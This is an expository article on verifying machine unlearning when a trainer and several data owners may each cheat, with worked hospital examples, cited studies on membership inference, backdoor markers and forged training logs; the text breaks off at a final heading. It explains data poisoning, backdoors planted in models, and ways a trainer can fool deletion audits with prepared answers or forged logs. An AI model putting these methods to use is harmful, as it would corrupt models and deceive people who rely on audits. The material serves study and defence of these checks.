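# Machine learning with several data owners: protecting owners from a dishonest trainer and the trainer from dishonest owners

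## Why can neither the trainer nor the data owners simply be trusted?

Machine learning fits a mathematical model to examples so that the model can make predictions about new cases. Often one party, the trainer, trains a model on data from several data owners. A single hospital, for example, may have too few patients with a rare disease to train a useful diagnostic model, and a company that builds such models may have no patients. An owner may later want its data removed, for instance because a patient has withdrawn consent or has a right to erasure under a law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. After the owner's file is deleted, the trained model still carries traces of the file's contents. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influences it.

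Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe threats from both sides in *zkUnlearner*, a design for proving deletions cryptographically. They assume that the trainer wants a good model and so has no reason to spoil it, but does have a reason to keep the influence of data it was told to delete if that data improves the model. Owners may want to sabotage the model, either by submitting altered data or by filing deletion requests that lower its quality. Wang and colleagues conclude that contributions need checking as much as deletions do.

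Other work often protects against dishonesty from only one side. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, assume an honest service provider. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) assumes that the server is dishonest and every contributing device is honest.

For example, a company (the trainer) might train a diagnostic model on eight patient records from three hospitals (the data owners). Each record contains a scan, a diagnosis and the patient's age. Hospital A holds records 1 to 3, for patients aged 52, 61 and 70. Hospital B holds records 4 to 6, for patients aged 57, 66 and 75. Hospital C holds records 7 and 8, for patients aged 49 and 81.

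### Who sees what

In central training, the hospitals send their records to the company, which sees all eight records and the model. In the version that Wang and colleagues study, each hospital has its own secure channel to the company, so no hospital sees another's records, and the model also stays private. The company can inspect record 5 before using it, which helps against bad data. A hospital sees almost nothing of what happens after it sends its records.

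Federated learning keeps the records in the hospitals. The company sends out the current model, each hospital uses its own records to work out an update to the model, and the company averages the three updates into the next version. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) gives medical records as a classic example of data that suits this method, because they are scattered across health systems and hard to bring together. The company now sees three updates and no records, while every hospital sees the model in each round. An update is a long list of numbers, and the company cannot tell directly from it whether hospital B computed it on records 4 to 6, computed it on other records or made it up.

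In the federated setting, it is also an open question who should carry out a deletion. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes letting the owner who requested the deletion do it. That owner then depends less on the trainer, but a malicious owner could tamper with the shared model while pretending to unlearn data.

Secure multi-party computation divides the work among several servers, none of which can read the data. Suppose a hospital wants to contribute the age 66. It picks a random number between 0 and 999, say 412, and sends it to one server, then sends 654 to another. These two numbers, called shares, add up to 1,066, and dropping the thousands leaves 66. Each share alone is random and reveals nothing about the age. The servers follow a fixed protocol to add and multiply shares, and they combine them at the end to reveal only the agreed result, here the trained model.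 The data stay secret as long as the servers do not pool their shares. This secrecy also protects a dishonest hospital, because nobody can look at a record to judge whether it makes sense.

### How a record enters a model, and how it leaves

A model consists of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training usually begins with random parameters and improves them in small steps. For each step the trainer draws a minibatch, a small group of records, and measures with a loss function how wrong the model's predictions are on them. The gradient of the loss shows in which direction, and how strongly, the loss rises as each parameter changes. The trainer moves the parameters the opposite way:

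$$w^{(t+1)} = w^{(t)} - \frac{\eta}{|d|}\sum_{m=1}^{|d|}\nabla\mathcal{L}\big(w^{(t)},(x_m,y_m)\big)$$

$w^{(t)}$ is the model's parameters after $t$ steps, $d$ is the minibatch and $|d|$ is the number of records in it. Each record is a pair $(x_m,y_m)$, where $x_m$ is the scan and age and $y_m$ is the correct diagnosis. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For example, a model might have a single parameter, currently 0.50, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a minibatch of records 3 and 5. If record 3 gives a gradient of 0.6 and record 5 a gradient of 0.2, their average is 0.4 and the parameter moves to 0.46. The individual gradients affect the model only through this average. With minibatches of two, one pass through the eight records, called an epoch, takes four steps, and training normally takes many epochs.

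Now hospital B asks for the deletion of record 5. Its direct share in that step was 0.01, and the company could add this back. But the next step started from 0.46, so the gradients of all later minibatches depended on record 5 as well. Removing its influence completely means starting again without it. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, write the two options as follows, with $\Delta_{e,r}$ for the change that record $r$ makes to the parameters in epoch $e$, $D$ for the dataset and $r^*$ for the deleted record:

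$$\text{exact:}\quad w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{e}\sum_{r\in D\setminus\{r^*\}}\Delta_{e,r} \qquad\qquad \text{approximate:}\quad w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{trained}} - \sum_{e}\Delta_{e,r^*}$$

Exact unlearning retrains the model without the deleted data, so every $\Delta$ in the first formula is recalculated. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model to resemble a retrained one. The second formula shows one such method, which subtracts the direct changes and leaves the indirect ones in place. Another runs training backwards for a while to raise the loss on the deleted record.

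Even exact unlearning has no single correct result. Two honest training runs on the same records end with different parameters because the starting point and the order of minibatches are random. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore require an unlearning method to produce the same distribution of models as training that never included the record. An owner who receives one model cannot tell from its parameters which distribution it came from.

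The same researchers proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the best-known way to do exact unlearning with less computation. It splits the data into separate shards and trains one model on each, and the models vote on every prediction. In the example, the shards could hold records 1, 4 and 7, records 2, 5 and 8, and records 3 and 6. When hospital B withdraws record 5, the company retrains only the second model. It can save more time by training on each shard one slice at a time and storing the parameters before every new slice. If the second model was trained on records 2, 5 and 8 in that order, the company goes back to the parameters it stored after record 2 and continues with record 8.

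Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each and unlearned data 4.63 times faster than full retraining on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy by one common measure fell by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained model reduced that drop to about two points. The speed-up from sharding also disappears once the number of deletion requests reaches about three times the number of shards. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, describes an unsolved dilemma in which more shards reduce the computation needed for each deletion but leave more models to train and maintain.

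Trainers of large models therefore mostly use approximate unlearning methods. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) describes methods without formal guarantees as the default, and notes that they usually have no proven limit on how much the resulting model differs from a retrained one. So even if the trainer is honest, an unknown amount of an owner's data may remain in the model.

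### What a trainer gains by faking a deletion

A trainer who falsely claims to have deleted an owner's data first saves time and money. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reports that retraining on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, took 701 seconds, against 60 seconds for the approximate method it proposes and 7.8 seconds for the fastest alternative. The timings are only indicative because several jobs shared one processor, but the gap is too wide for that to explain. Saving twelve minutes is too little to motivate fraud. For language models with billions of parameters, however, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive, while falsely announcing a deletion takes no more effort than it does for a small model.

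Faking a deletion also keeps the model as good as it was, which *SMS* (2025) treats as a central motive for dishonest servers. This motive is stronger for some records than for others. If record 7 is the only one of the eight with a rare disease, the company loses far more by deleting it than by deleting record 2. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* makes the same point about high-value and long-term contributors, and adds that a server may remove only part of a contribution and report that it removed all of it.

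Companies have broken promises about deleting stored data, which is far easier than removing the data's influence on a model. In 2023 Amazon agreed to a $25 million settlement over its voice assistant Alexa. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, Amazon deleted users' voice recordings in some places but kept transcripts elsewhere, in a form it could use for product development. The complaint alleges that Amazon noticed a similar problem with location data in early 2018 and, after faulty fixes, did not fully solve it until early 2022. Part of this looks more like disorder than a plan, but the result was the same for users who had tried to delete their data.

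Outsiders have even less evidence when a model is involved. In April 2026 the facial-recognition company Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted 3 million photos of users of the dating site OkCupid, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them (Reuters, *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026). Both statements came from the company itself, which did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. The statements may well be true, and nobody accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

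### What an owner gains by cheating

Owners who train a model together may also compete with one another. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, treat this as a game in which each participant profits from a good model of its own and from bad models in the hands of the others. In the simplest version, $N$ participants want to estimate an average $\mu$, and participant $i$ receives the reward

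$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\|\theta^j-\mu\|^2 \;-\; \lambda_i\,\|\theta^i-\mu\|^2$$

where $\theta^j$ is the estimate that participant $j$ ends up with and $\lambda_i$ expresses how much $i$ cares about its own accuracy compared with the errors of its rivals.

A data owner can gain by lying because it can correct for its own lie, while the other owners cannot. The average ages in the three hospitals are 61, 66 and 65, and the company averages these to 64. If hospital A reports 91 instead of 61, the company announces 74. Hospital A knows that its extra 30 raised the average by 10, so it subtracts 10 and gets the correct 64, while hospitals B and C are left with 74. Dorner and colleagues show that, for a broad class of such moves, rational participants distort their messages so strongly that nobody learns anything useful. Payments that penalise suspicious messages can restore honesty,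 and they cancel out on average when everyone is honest. All this assumes that participants profit from each other's errors, which might be true of hospitals that compete for the same patients but probably isn't true of hospitals in different countries.

Data owners may have reasons besides open rivalry to send harmful updates. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) lists privacy worries and the cost of gathering data, and argues that differences between the owners' data can be enough on their own. Some people poison data in protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes artists who subtly alter their pictures before posting them so that AI systems learn less from them.

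An owner may also want to learn about other owners' data, and a deletion request can help it do so. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the median. Suppose the company publishes the median age of the eight patients, taking the lower of the two middle values. The ages are 49, 52, 57, 61, 66, 70, 75 and 81, so it publishes 61. Hospital C then withdraws record 7, which belongs to the 49-year-old. The company honestly recomputes the median from the remaining seven ages and publishes 66. Hospital C has now learned the age of another hospital's patient, who had not asked for any change.

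Cohen and colleagues concede that an exact median exposes somebody's value even without deletions, so they also prove a stronger result. They describe a task that an algorithm can solve once under differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much a result reveals about any single record. But if the trainer retrains perfectly after each deletion, an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by withdrawing its own records one at a time. The number of records the attacker needs grows very slowly with the size of the dataset. The task is artificial, so the theorem does not show that ordinary diagnostic models leak this badly, but it does show that exact unlearning gives no general protection to the owners who stay.

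### Hashes, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Several defences against these kinds of cheating use three cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same value. If hospital B changes a single digit in record 5, the hash changes too.

A commitment is a short value that fixes data or a model without revealing it. Hospital B can publish a commitment to its three records before training begins. Nobody can read the records from it, and hospital B cannot later pretend it committed to different ones. A hash alone fixes the data but may not hide it, because anyone could hash every age from 0 to 120 and see which one matches. The committing party therefore mixes in a secret random number.

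A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The company could use such a proof to show that a committed model results from the agreed training procedure on committed records, without revealing the model or the records. Because the proof only links the committed model to the committed records, it cannot establish that record 5 describes a real patient, or that the doctors who use the service get their answers from the committed model.

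### The threats

A trainer can cheat the owners in these ways:

1. It keeps the influence of deleted data. The company tells hospital B that record 5 is gone and leaves the model as it was, or nearly so. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, points out that a trainer in control of the whole process can also alter its logs, or tune the model until it passes the owner's test.

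2. It adds the data again under another name. The company deletes record 5 and later takes in an identical record from an invented ninth patient. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that a public log of all additions could expose the repetition, but an honest owner might happen to hold the same data, and they leave the problem unsolved.

3. It goes on serving the old model. The company retrains honestly, shows the new model to an inspector and lets the old one answer the doctors' queries. The test in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines the model that the trainer submits, and leaves open whether this is the model in use.

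4. It keeps raw copies. In central training no protocol can prevent this. Wang and colleagues think a trainer unlikely to leak data to third parties, because the data gives it an edge over competitors. The same edge is a reason to keep a copy for itself.

5. It refuses or alters requests. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) proposes softening an unwelcome deletion by substituting a similar real record for the one named in the request. Against a saboteur this is a defence, but a trainer could do the same to an honest patient.

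The owners have their own ways of cheating, some aimed at the trainer and some at each other:

6. They poison the training data, which means contributing data designed to make the model misbehave. Poisoning can lower accuracy in general or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A diagnostic model with a backdoor might read scans correctly until one arrives with a small mark in the corner, and then report a healthy patient. The UK's AI Security Institute found that as few as 250 documents were enough to poison each of four language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

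7. They swap data after commitment. Hospital B commits to three sound records, passes every check on them and then computes its federated updates from others.

8. They file spurious deletion requests, which serve to harm the model and not to withdraw data. In the plainest case the request names records that the owner never contributed. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, describe slightly altered records that make the trainer remove more than it should. Comparing hashes with the training set exposes them.

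9. They file harmful requests that are valid, in the sense that the owner really did contribute the data. Comparing hashes is no help here. An attack in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) plants a weak backdoor during training and strengthens it later by asking only for the deletion of clean, unaltered records.

10. They flood the trainer with work. *FedUP* (2025) sets a minimum number of training rounds between two unlearning operations, so that attackers cannot force one costly clean-up after another. Liu and colleagues also describe poisoned data that makes cheap approximate updates fail sooner and so brings on full retraining.

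11. They extract other owners' data, as hospital C did with the median. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) describes a participant who sends chosen contributions and deletions before and after another owner's deletion and compares the models that come back. The attack needs a quiet interval in which no one else changes the model. Checking who owns each record blocks the invented deletions, but the attacker can still learn from valid additions unless the trainer publishes fewer or noisier models.

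## Can an owner detect a faked deletion from the model or the training log?

The company reports that it has deleted record 5. Hospital B can check this by querying the new model or asking for the log of the training run. Either check may catch a trainer that has neither deleted the record nor prepared for the check, but a trainer that expects the check is harder to catch.

### Questioning the model about the deleted records

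A model usually does better on records it trained on than on new ones, so the simplest test measures its accuracy on the records that were supposed to be deleted. After a real deletion, the score should fall to the level of unseen data. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on standard datasets and then retrained them without a tenth of the images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small network scored 99.47 on those images before the deletion and 96.43 after honest retraining. (These are F1 scores out of 100, with every class weighted equally.) The retrained network still did well because the deleted digits look much like the others. An owner that measures 98 cannot conclude much, since only the trainer can find out what an honestly retrained model would score.

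Membership inference means guessing from a model's answers whether a record was in the training data. One common method trains a second, smaller model to distinguish the first model's answers on training records, which tend to be more confident, from its answers on other records. Zhang and colleagues scored this method on a scale where 100 is perfect separation and 50 is chance. Before any deletion, it scored 72.59 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and 59.67 on SVHN (house numbers), but only 50.60 on MNIST. A trainer could therefore leave the MNIST model untouched and still pass the test. The owner also needs comparable data of its own and, for some versions of the test, nearly as much computing power as the trainer.

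### Planting a backdoor as a marker

An owner can make its data easier to recognise by planting a backdoor in it. Sommer and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test called Athena in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues used it in their experiments. Before handing over its images, the owner adds a small pattern, such as four white pixels, to some of them and gives these images a wrong label of its choice. A model trained on them learns to assign that label to any image with the pattern. After the deletion, the owner sends the model $n$ new images with the pattern and counts how often it returns the wrong label.

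Let $p_{\text{kept}}$ be the probability that the trigger works if the data is still in the model, and $p_{\text{gone}}$ the probability of getting the same label by chance after a real deletion. The owner accuses the trainer if the label comes back at least $c$ times. It can then make two kinds of error:

$$P(\text{false accusation})=\sum_{k=c}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_{\text{gone}}^{\,k}(1-p_{\text{gone}})^{n-k}\qquad P(\text{missed fake})=\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\binom{n}{k}p_{\text{kept}}^{\,k}(1-p_{\text{kept}})^{n-k}$$

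Suppose the trigger works 90% of the time while the data is in the model and 10% of the time after it is deleted. If the owner sends ten queries and accuses the trainer when the trigger works at least five times, the owner falsely accuses an honest trainer in 0.16% of cases and misses a fake in 0.015%. With a weaker backdoor, whose trigger works only half the time while the data is in the model, the owner misses 38% of fakes. Zhang and colleagues sent 30 queries and capped false accusations at 0.1%. Their trigger worked 93.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, against a chance rate of 8.8%, and the probability of missing an untouched model was about $5\times10^{-20}$.

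These tiny error rates assume that the queries are independent and that the owner knows both probabilities. The owner also has to plant the backdoor before training starts, and a hospital with three records may not be able to plant a strong one. The test only shows whether the marked images are gone, so a trainer that recognises the pattern could remove those and keep the owner's other records. Backdoored images are also poisoned data, which a careful trainer would screen out, so this protection for owners conflicts with the trainer's protection against dishonest owners.

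### Prepared answers

All these tests rely on answers from the trainer's own system. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu describe two ways a dishonest trainer can fake them. The first is for requests to delete a whole class, such as every photograph of one person in a face-recognition model. The trainer retrains only the final layer, which turns the output of the earlier layers into a prediction, until the predictions for that class look confused. The second is for individual records and doesn't change the model. A filter recognises queries about records on the deletion list and returns a stored answer that the model once gave to a similar image from outside the training data.

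Zhou, Zhu and Liu tried both deceptions on three image datasets against three tests: accuracy, a membership inference test called LiRA, and a comparison of the model's answers before and after the request. The deceptive answers passed 97.0% of audits for whole classes and 97.7% for individual records, and the rate was at least 94% for every combination of test and dataset. LiRA accepted only 79% to 92% of genuine deletions of individual records, depending on the dataset and the unlearning method. The filter matches only exact copies, so an owner might get round it by querying slightly altered versions of its records, though a trainer could extend the filter to near matches.

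### Looking inside the model

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called a representation. Neither deception changes these lists, and so Zhou, Zhu and Liu propose to compare them directly. Their test runs the original model and the new one on the forget set, and also on an equal number of retained records that serve as controls. For each record it measures four changes:

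- whether different units of the layer are now the most active;
- how far the representation has turned in direction;
- whether the record still has the same nearest neighbours among a set of reference records;
- whether it still lies as close to records of its own class.

Retraining shifts every representation a little, so the test subtracts the average change in the controls from the average change in the forget set. It then shuffles the labels "deleted" and "retained" among the records many times to estimate how large a difference arises by chance. The deletion passes if the second-largest of the four differences is larger than chance would explain, so one odd measurement cannot decide the result.

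The test correctly classified 98.9% of whole-class deletions and 94.9% of record deletions, and it rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions. An earlier internal test, which compares gradients, rejected only 16% of the deceptive submissions for classes and 80% of those for records. The new test is weaker when the trainer deletes only part of the requested data. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the trainer removed only three-quarters of the requested records before retraining, and the test still accepted the result 65% of the time. The corresponding rate for whole classes was 84%. A trainer that keeps the most valuable quarter of an owner's data therefore has a good chance of passing.

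The verifier also has to run both models in an environment that exposes their internal representations, trust that the environment reports them accurately, and have retained records to use as controls. For hospital B, this means running both versions of the company's model on scans from the other hospitals, so in practice an independent auditor would have to do it. The auditor could not check the deletion of record 5 alone, because with one deleted record and one control there are only two ways to assign the labels, and shuffling them can never rule out chance. The main experiments deleted a whole class or a tenth of the training data.

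Zhou, Zhu and Liu argue that deceiving this test would take a lot of effort, because the trainer would have to change the model's internal processing in several coordinated ways without knowing which controls the verifier will use. But a trainer willing to make that effort could instead retrain the model on carefully chosen records, which also defeats the strictest check on training logs.

### Replaying the training log

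Jia and colleagues introduced proof of learning in 2021 to show that somebody did the work of training a model. During training, the trainer regularly logs the model's parameters as a checkpoint, along with the minibatches and settings that led from one checkpoint to the next. A verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the logged step and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly because computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The verifier therefore accepts any step whose result lies within a small distance of the logged checkpoint.

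The same log does not prove that the company trained without record 5, even if every step replays correctly and the record appears in no minibatch. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a minibatch without the record can have nearly the same average gradient as one with it, and so produce nearly the same step. The company can therefore train on record 5 and then swap such minibatches into the log, which is called forging.

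In the earlier example, records 3 and 5 had gradients of 0.6 and 0.2, and the model's single parameter moved from 0.50 to 0.46. Suppose record 8 has a gradient of 0.21 at 0.50. The company replaces record 5 with record 8 in the log and leaves the checkpoints alone. A verifier who repeats the step with records 3 and 8 gets 0.4595, so the step passes if the tolerance is 0.001. The log now describes a training run that never used record 5 but ends in exactly the old model. Forging a step is harder with real models because thousands or billions of parameters have to match at once.

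Proof of learning was a reasonable defence against model theft, which it was designed to prevent. A thief has only the finished model and would have to invent a plausible history of the whole training run. The trainer already has the true history and needs to alter only the steps that used the deleted record. If each epoch uses the record in one step, a run of 30 epochs requires 30 forged steps.

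### How likely is a successful forgery?

Thudi and colleagues prove that forging becomes easy when minibatches are large. Suppose all records come independently from the same distribution. The average gradient of a large minibatch then lies close to the average for the whole distribution, and so does that of any other large minibatch. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the update that a single record causes, summed over all parameters, and let $b$ be the number of records in a minibatch. By Chebyshev's inequality, the minibatch's update misses the overall average by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most

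$$q=\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If the original minibatch and a substitute both lie within $\varepsilon$ of the average, they lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. With $n$ substitutes to choose from, all of them miss with probability at most $q^n$. For a log of $m$ steps this gives

$$P(\text{every step can be forged within }2\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\big[(1-q)(1-q^{\,n})\big]^{m}$$

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, although they draw on the same pool of records. As $b$ grows, $q$ shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches 1 for any fixed tolerance and log length. A trainer that can choose its minibatch size and keep collecting data can therefore make forging almost certain to work.

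For realistic sizes the bound is much less informative. If $q=0.1$ and there are plenty of substitutes, it guarantees a success rate of about 0.9 for one step but only about $10^{-46}$ for 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing a one-in-two chance over 1,000 steps requires $q$ to be about 0.0007, which takes minibatches some 140 times as large or a tolerance 12 times as loose. The bound is only a minimum, so the true probability may be far higher, and the figure of $10^{-46}$ doesn't show that forging is nearly impossible. That figure is also for replacing every minibatch in the log. Deleting one record from a 30-epoch run means replacing only the 30 minibatches that contain it, for which the bound with $q=0.1$ is about 4%.

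Thudi and colleagues also tested forging on a small network, LeNet-5, trained on MNIST. For each step they forged, they drew a random pool of records that excluded the deleted one, formed many random minibatches from the pool and kept the minibatch whose update came closest to the original. With 1,000 records per minibatch, the forged step typically missed the logged checkpoint by about $10^{-6}$. Even with a pool of 1,000 records, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$. Minibatch size affected the error most, as the theory predicts, and swapping individual records afterwards reduced it only slightly. They forged a sample of separate steps from different runs and did not compare the errors with the rounding noise of an honest replay.

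### Can a verifier tell forgery from rounding noise?

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four models on images, text and tabular data, and replayed the logged steps ten times. For LeNet on MNIST, honest replays deviated by about $10^{-8}$ on the same type of graphics card and about $10^{-7}$ on another type. The researchers then applied the published forging methods to the same logs. When the forger had to replace a whole minibatch, its error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest deviation at the usual 32-bit precision. When it had to replace a single record, the error varied during training from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest deviation.

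Early training steps are harder to forge because the model still gets many records wrong, and those records have large gradients that few others can match. Later, a record's gradient becomes small, and almost any other well-learned record can replace it. Since each record is used once in every epoch, the trainer has to forge the hard early steps as well as the easy late ones. A verifier that sets its tolerance at the level of the noise in honest training should therefore catch the known forging methods.

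The right tolerance is hard to set. When software fixed the order of all calculations, Suliman and colleagues found no deviation between replays on the same type of card. Between two different types, the deviation rose to about $10^{-6}$, as large as the smallest forging error that Thudi and colleagues reported for the same kind of network. A verifier without the trainer's type of card would have to reject some honest trainers or accept forgeries with errors that small. Low-precision number formats make the problem worse. With bfloat16, which developers often use for large models, honest deviations reached $6\times10^{-4}$ in one model, and some single-record forgeries in minibatches of 100 deviated no more than honest replays did. The largest of the four models had 5.7 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, although the honest deviations did not grow with model size in this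 range.

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta and colleagues (2023) argue that a replay should match exactly if the verifier has the original software, hardware and random seeds, so any deviation is a sign of cheating. They give conditions under which no other set of training samples produces exactly the same step, and a verifier can check these efficiently at a given checkpoint. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including some that the method of Thudi and colleagues had classed as forgeable. The paper also reports that small errors grow during training until the final models clearly differ. A verifier with identical hardware could use this to detect forgery by replaying the whole run from the start, without returning to the logged checkpoint after each step.

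The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what counts as forging. Thudi and colleagues allow a small error at each step because no verifier can rely on replaying training exactly, whereas Baluta and colleagues allow none. The published attacks fail if no error is allowed, but the trainer must then keep its original hardware and software available for as long as an owner may ask for a check.

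### Could a forger invent better records?

So far the forger has chosen among existing training records. Suliman and colleagues also ask whether it could construct new ones that give exactly the same gradient. For fully connected networks, the simplest kind of neural network, they prove that this is impossible when each minibatch contains a single record with an ordinary class label. For larger minibatches, they prove that infinitely many alternatives exist whenever

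$$d\,b > d_1(d+b)$$

where $d$ is the number of input values per record, $b$ the number of records in the minibatch and $d_1$ the number of units in the first hidden layer. The left side counts the numbers the forger can change, and the right side counts the equations they must satisfy. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so for a network with 100 units in its first layer the condition holds from 115 records per minibatch upwards.

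These alternatives are mathematical solutions and may not be valid images. Pixel values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the solutions may contain fractions, negative numbers or values above 255. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient method for finding a valid solution and conjecture that no such method exists. If the owners and the trainer committed to the dataset before training, even valid invented records would be useless.

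Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimate how rare usable substitutes are. They consider all possible records whose gradient lies within $\varepsilon$ of the deleted record's gradient and measure the volume this set takes up in the space of all records. Under mild assumptions, the volume shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

Here $d$ is again the number of input values, and $r$ is the number of directions in which a record can change with little effect on the gradient. For linear regression, $r$ is 2, so with ten input values the exponent is 4. Making the tolerance ten times as strict then shrinks the bound by a factor of 10,000. The same scaling holds for minibatches.

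This result doesn't contradict the theorem of Thudi and colleagues, which holds the tolerance fixed and lets the minibatch grow, whereas Dixit and colleagues let the tolerance shrink. The result of Dixit and colleagues gives a verifier reason to set a strict tolerance. They add that a forger would have to rely on highly unusual records, which statistical tests on the logged minibatches could detect. This is plausible if the forger invents records, but less convincing if it searches a large pool of genuine ones, because a search can succeed even when a random draw is unlikely to. The bound also gives hardly any protection when $r$ is close to $d$, because its exponent is then close to zero.

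### Retraining that imitates the deleted data

All these replies concern logs that do not quite match the checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues describe a trainer whose log matches perfectly because it really retrains, starting from random parameters and using only retained records. However, it selects its minibatches instead of drawing them at random. At each step it draws a minibatch from the full dataset, including the deleted records. If the minibatch contains a deleted record, the trainer either substitutes retained records that give a similar gradient or replaces the deleted record with the most similar retained record of the same class. It then trains on the substitute and logs the step truthfully. Replaying the log exactly reveals no error, and no deleted record appears in it.

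The backdoor test doesn't catch this trainer either. If an owner has put its pattern on a picture of a cat and labelled it "ship", the most similar retained record with the label "ship" is a real ship without the pattern, so the model never learns the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the retrained model keeps information about the deleted data. Their measurements for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, except for the membership inference figures, where the network type may differ, give little support for this:

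| | Untouched model | Honest retraining | Retraining with imitated minibatches | Forged log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score on the deleted records | 100.00 | 83.60 | 83.81 | 100.00 |
| Membership inference (50 = guessing) | 72.59 | 48.97 | 48.93 | 72.41 |
| Success rate of the planted backdoor | 93.3% | 11.8% | 12.9% | 91.4% |

By all three measures, imitation gives almost the same result as honest retraining. The main exception is a score of 98.17 on the deleted MNIST images, against 96.43 for honest retraining, but the paper's fuller results give 96.36 for what appears to be the same experiment. Zhang and colleagues also prove that imitation brings the model within a stated distance of an optimum for the full dataset, but an honestly retrained model may come just as near if the deleted records resemble the rest.

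The trainer gains more when the deleted records are concentrated in a few classes. Honest retraining then reduced the CIFAR-10 network's F1 score on new images from 85.44 to 65.22, while imitation with the gradient search reached 76.51. On the deleted records, imitation scored 25.94 against 24.25 for honest retraining, a difference well within the variation between runs. Imitation seems to help mainly by adding training examples from the classes that have become rare. The honestly retrained network also scored lower on its own training records, 90.88 against 96.00, so part of the difference on new images may come from unfinished training. Either way, the trainer has used the deleted records to choose training examples, so it must have kept copies of them.

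Imitation escapes detection but retains little of what the model had learned. It also takes slightly longer than honest retraining, so it suits only a trainer that wants a better model, not one that wants to save money. Zhang and colleagues' forged log, in the last column, takes less computation. It alters the old log and keeps nearly everything the model had learned, but it is fairly easy to detect. The backdoor test catches it almost every time, and its replay errors, mostly below $10^{-3}$, are far larger than the noise Suliman and colleagues measured at normal precision. These results are reassuring about these two attacks, though a better way of choosing minibatches might retain more. Verifiable randomness would address this weakness by taking the choice of minibatches away from the trainer.

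### Does verification have to cover the procedure?

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. If training with record 5 and training without it can lead to the same parameters, nobody can tell from the parameters which took place. Their argument applies most strongly to approximate unlearning. Where forging works, the untouched model is already as close to a retrained one as the method requires, so a trainer could do nothing and still meet the definition.

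Stated this strongly, the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Thudi and colleagues prove that such cases exist for large enough minibatches, but they acknowledge not knowing what the examples look like. Ordinary models often carry traces of their training data. Membership inference distinguished the untouched CIFAR-10 model from the retrained one, and a planted backdoor did so almost without error. A test on the model can therefore give good evidence that a deletion was fake, provided the trainer has not prepared its answers.

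Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that the deletion was real. Accuracy and membership inference tests can fail to detect that the model is unchanged, prepared answers pass nearly every time, and the internal test often accepts a deletion that is only three-quarters complete. Thudi and colleagues are right that an owner that wants positive assurance has to know what the trainer did. The check has to cover which records the trainer was allowed to use, how it chose each minibatch and whether it calculated each step correctly.

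A full replay covers only the last of these. It takes about as much computation as the training, and whoever performs it sees every checkpoint and every record, including the other hospitals' records. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation instead, in which the trainer proves that it carried out a calculation correctly. They add that this would not be enough by itself, because a trainer could also give a valid proof for a calculation on forged minibatches.

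## How can a trainer prove that it trained on the agreed data and deleted what was asked?

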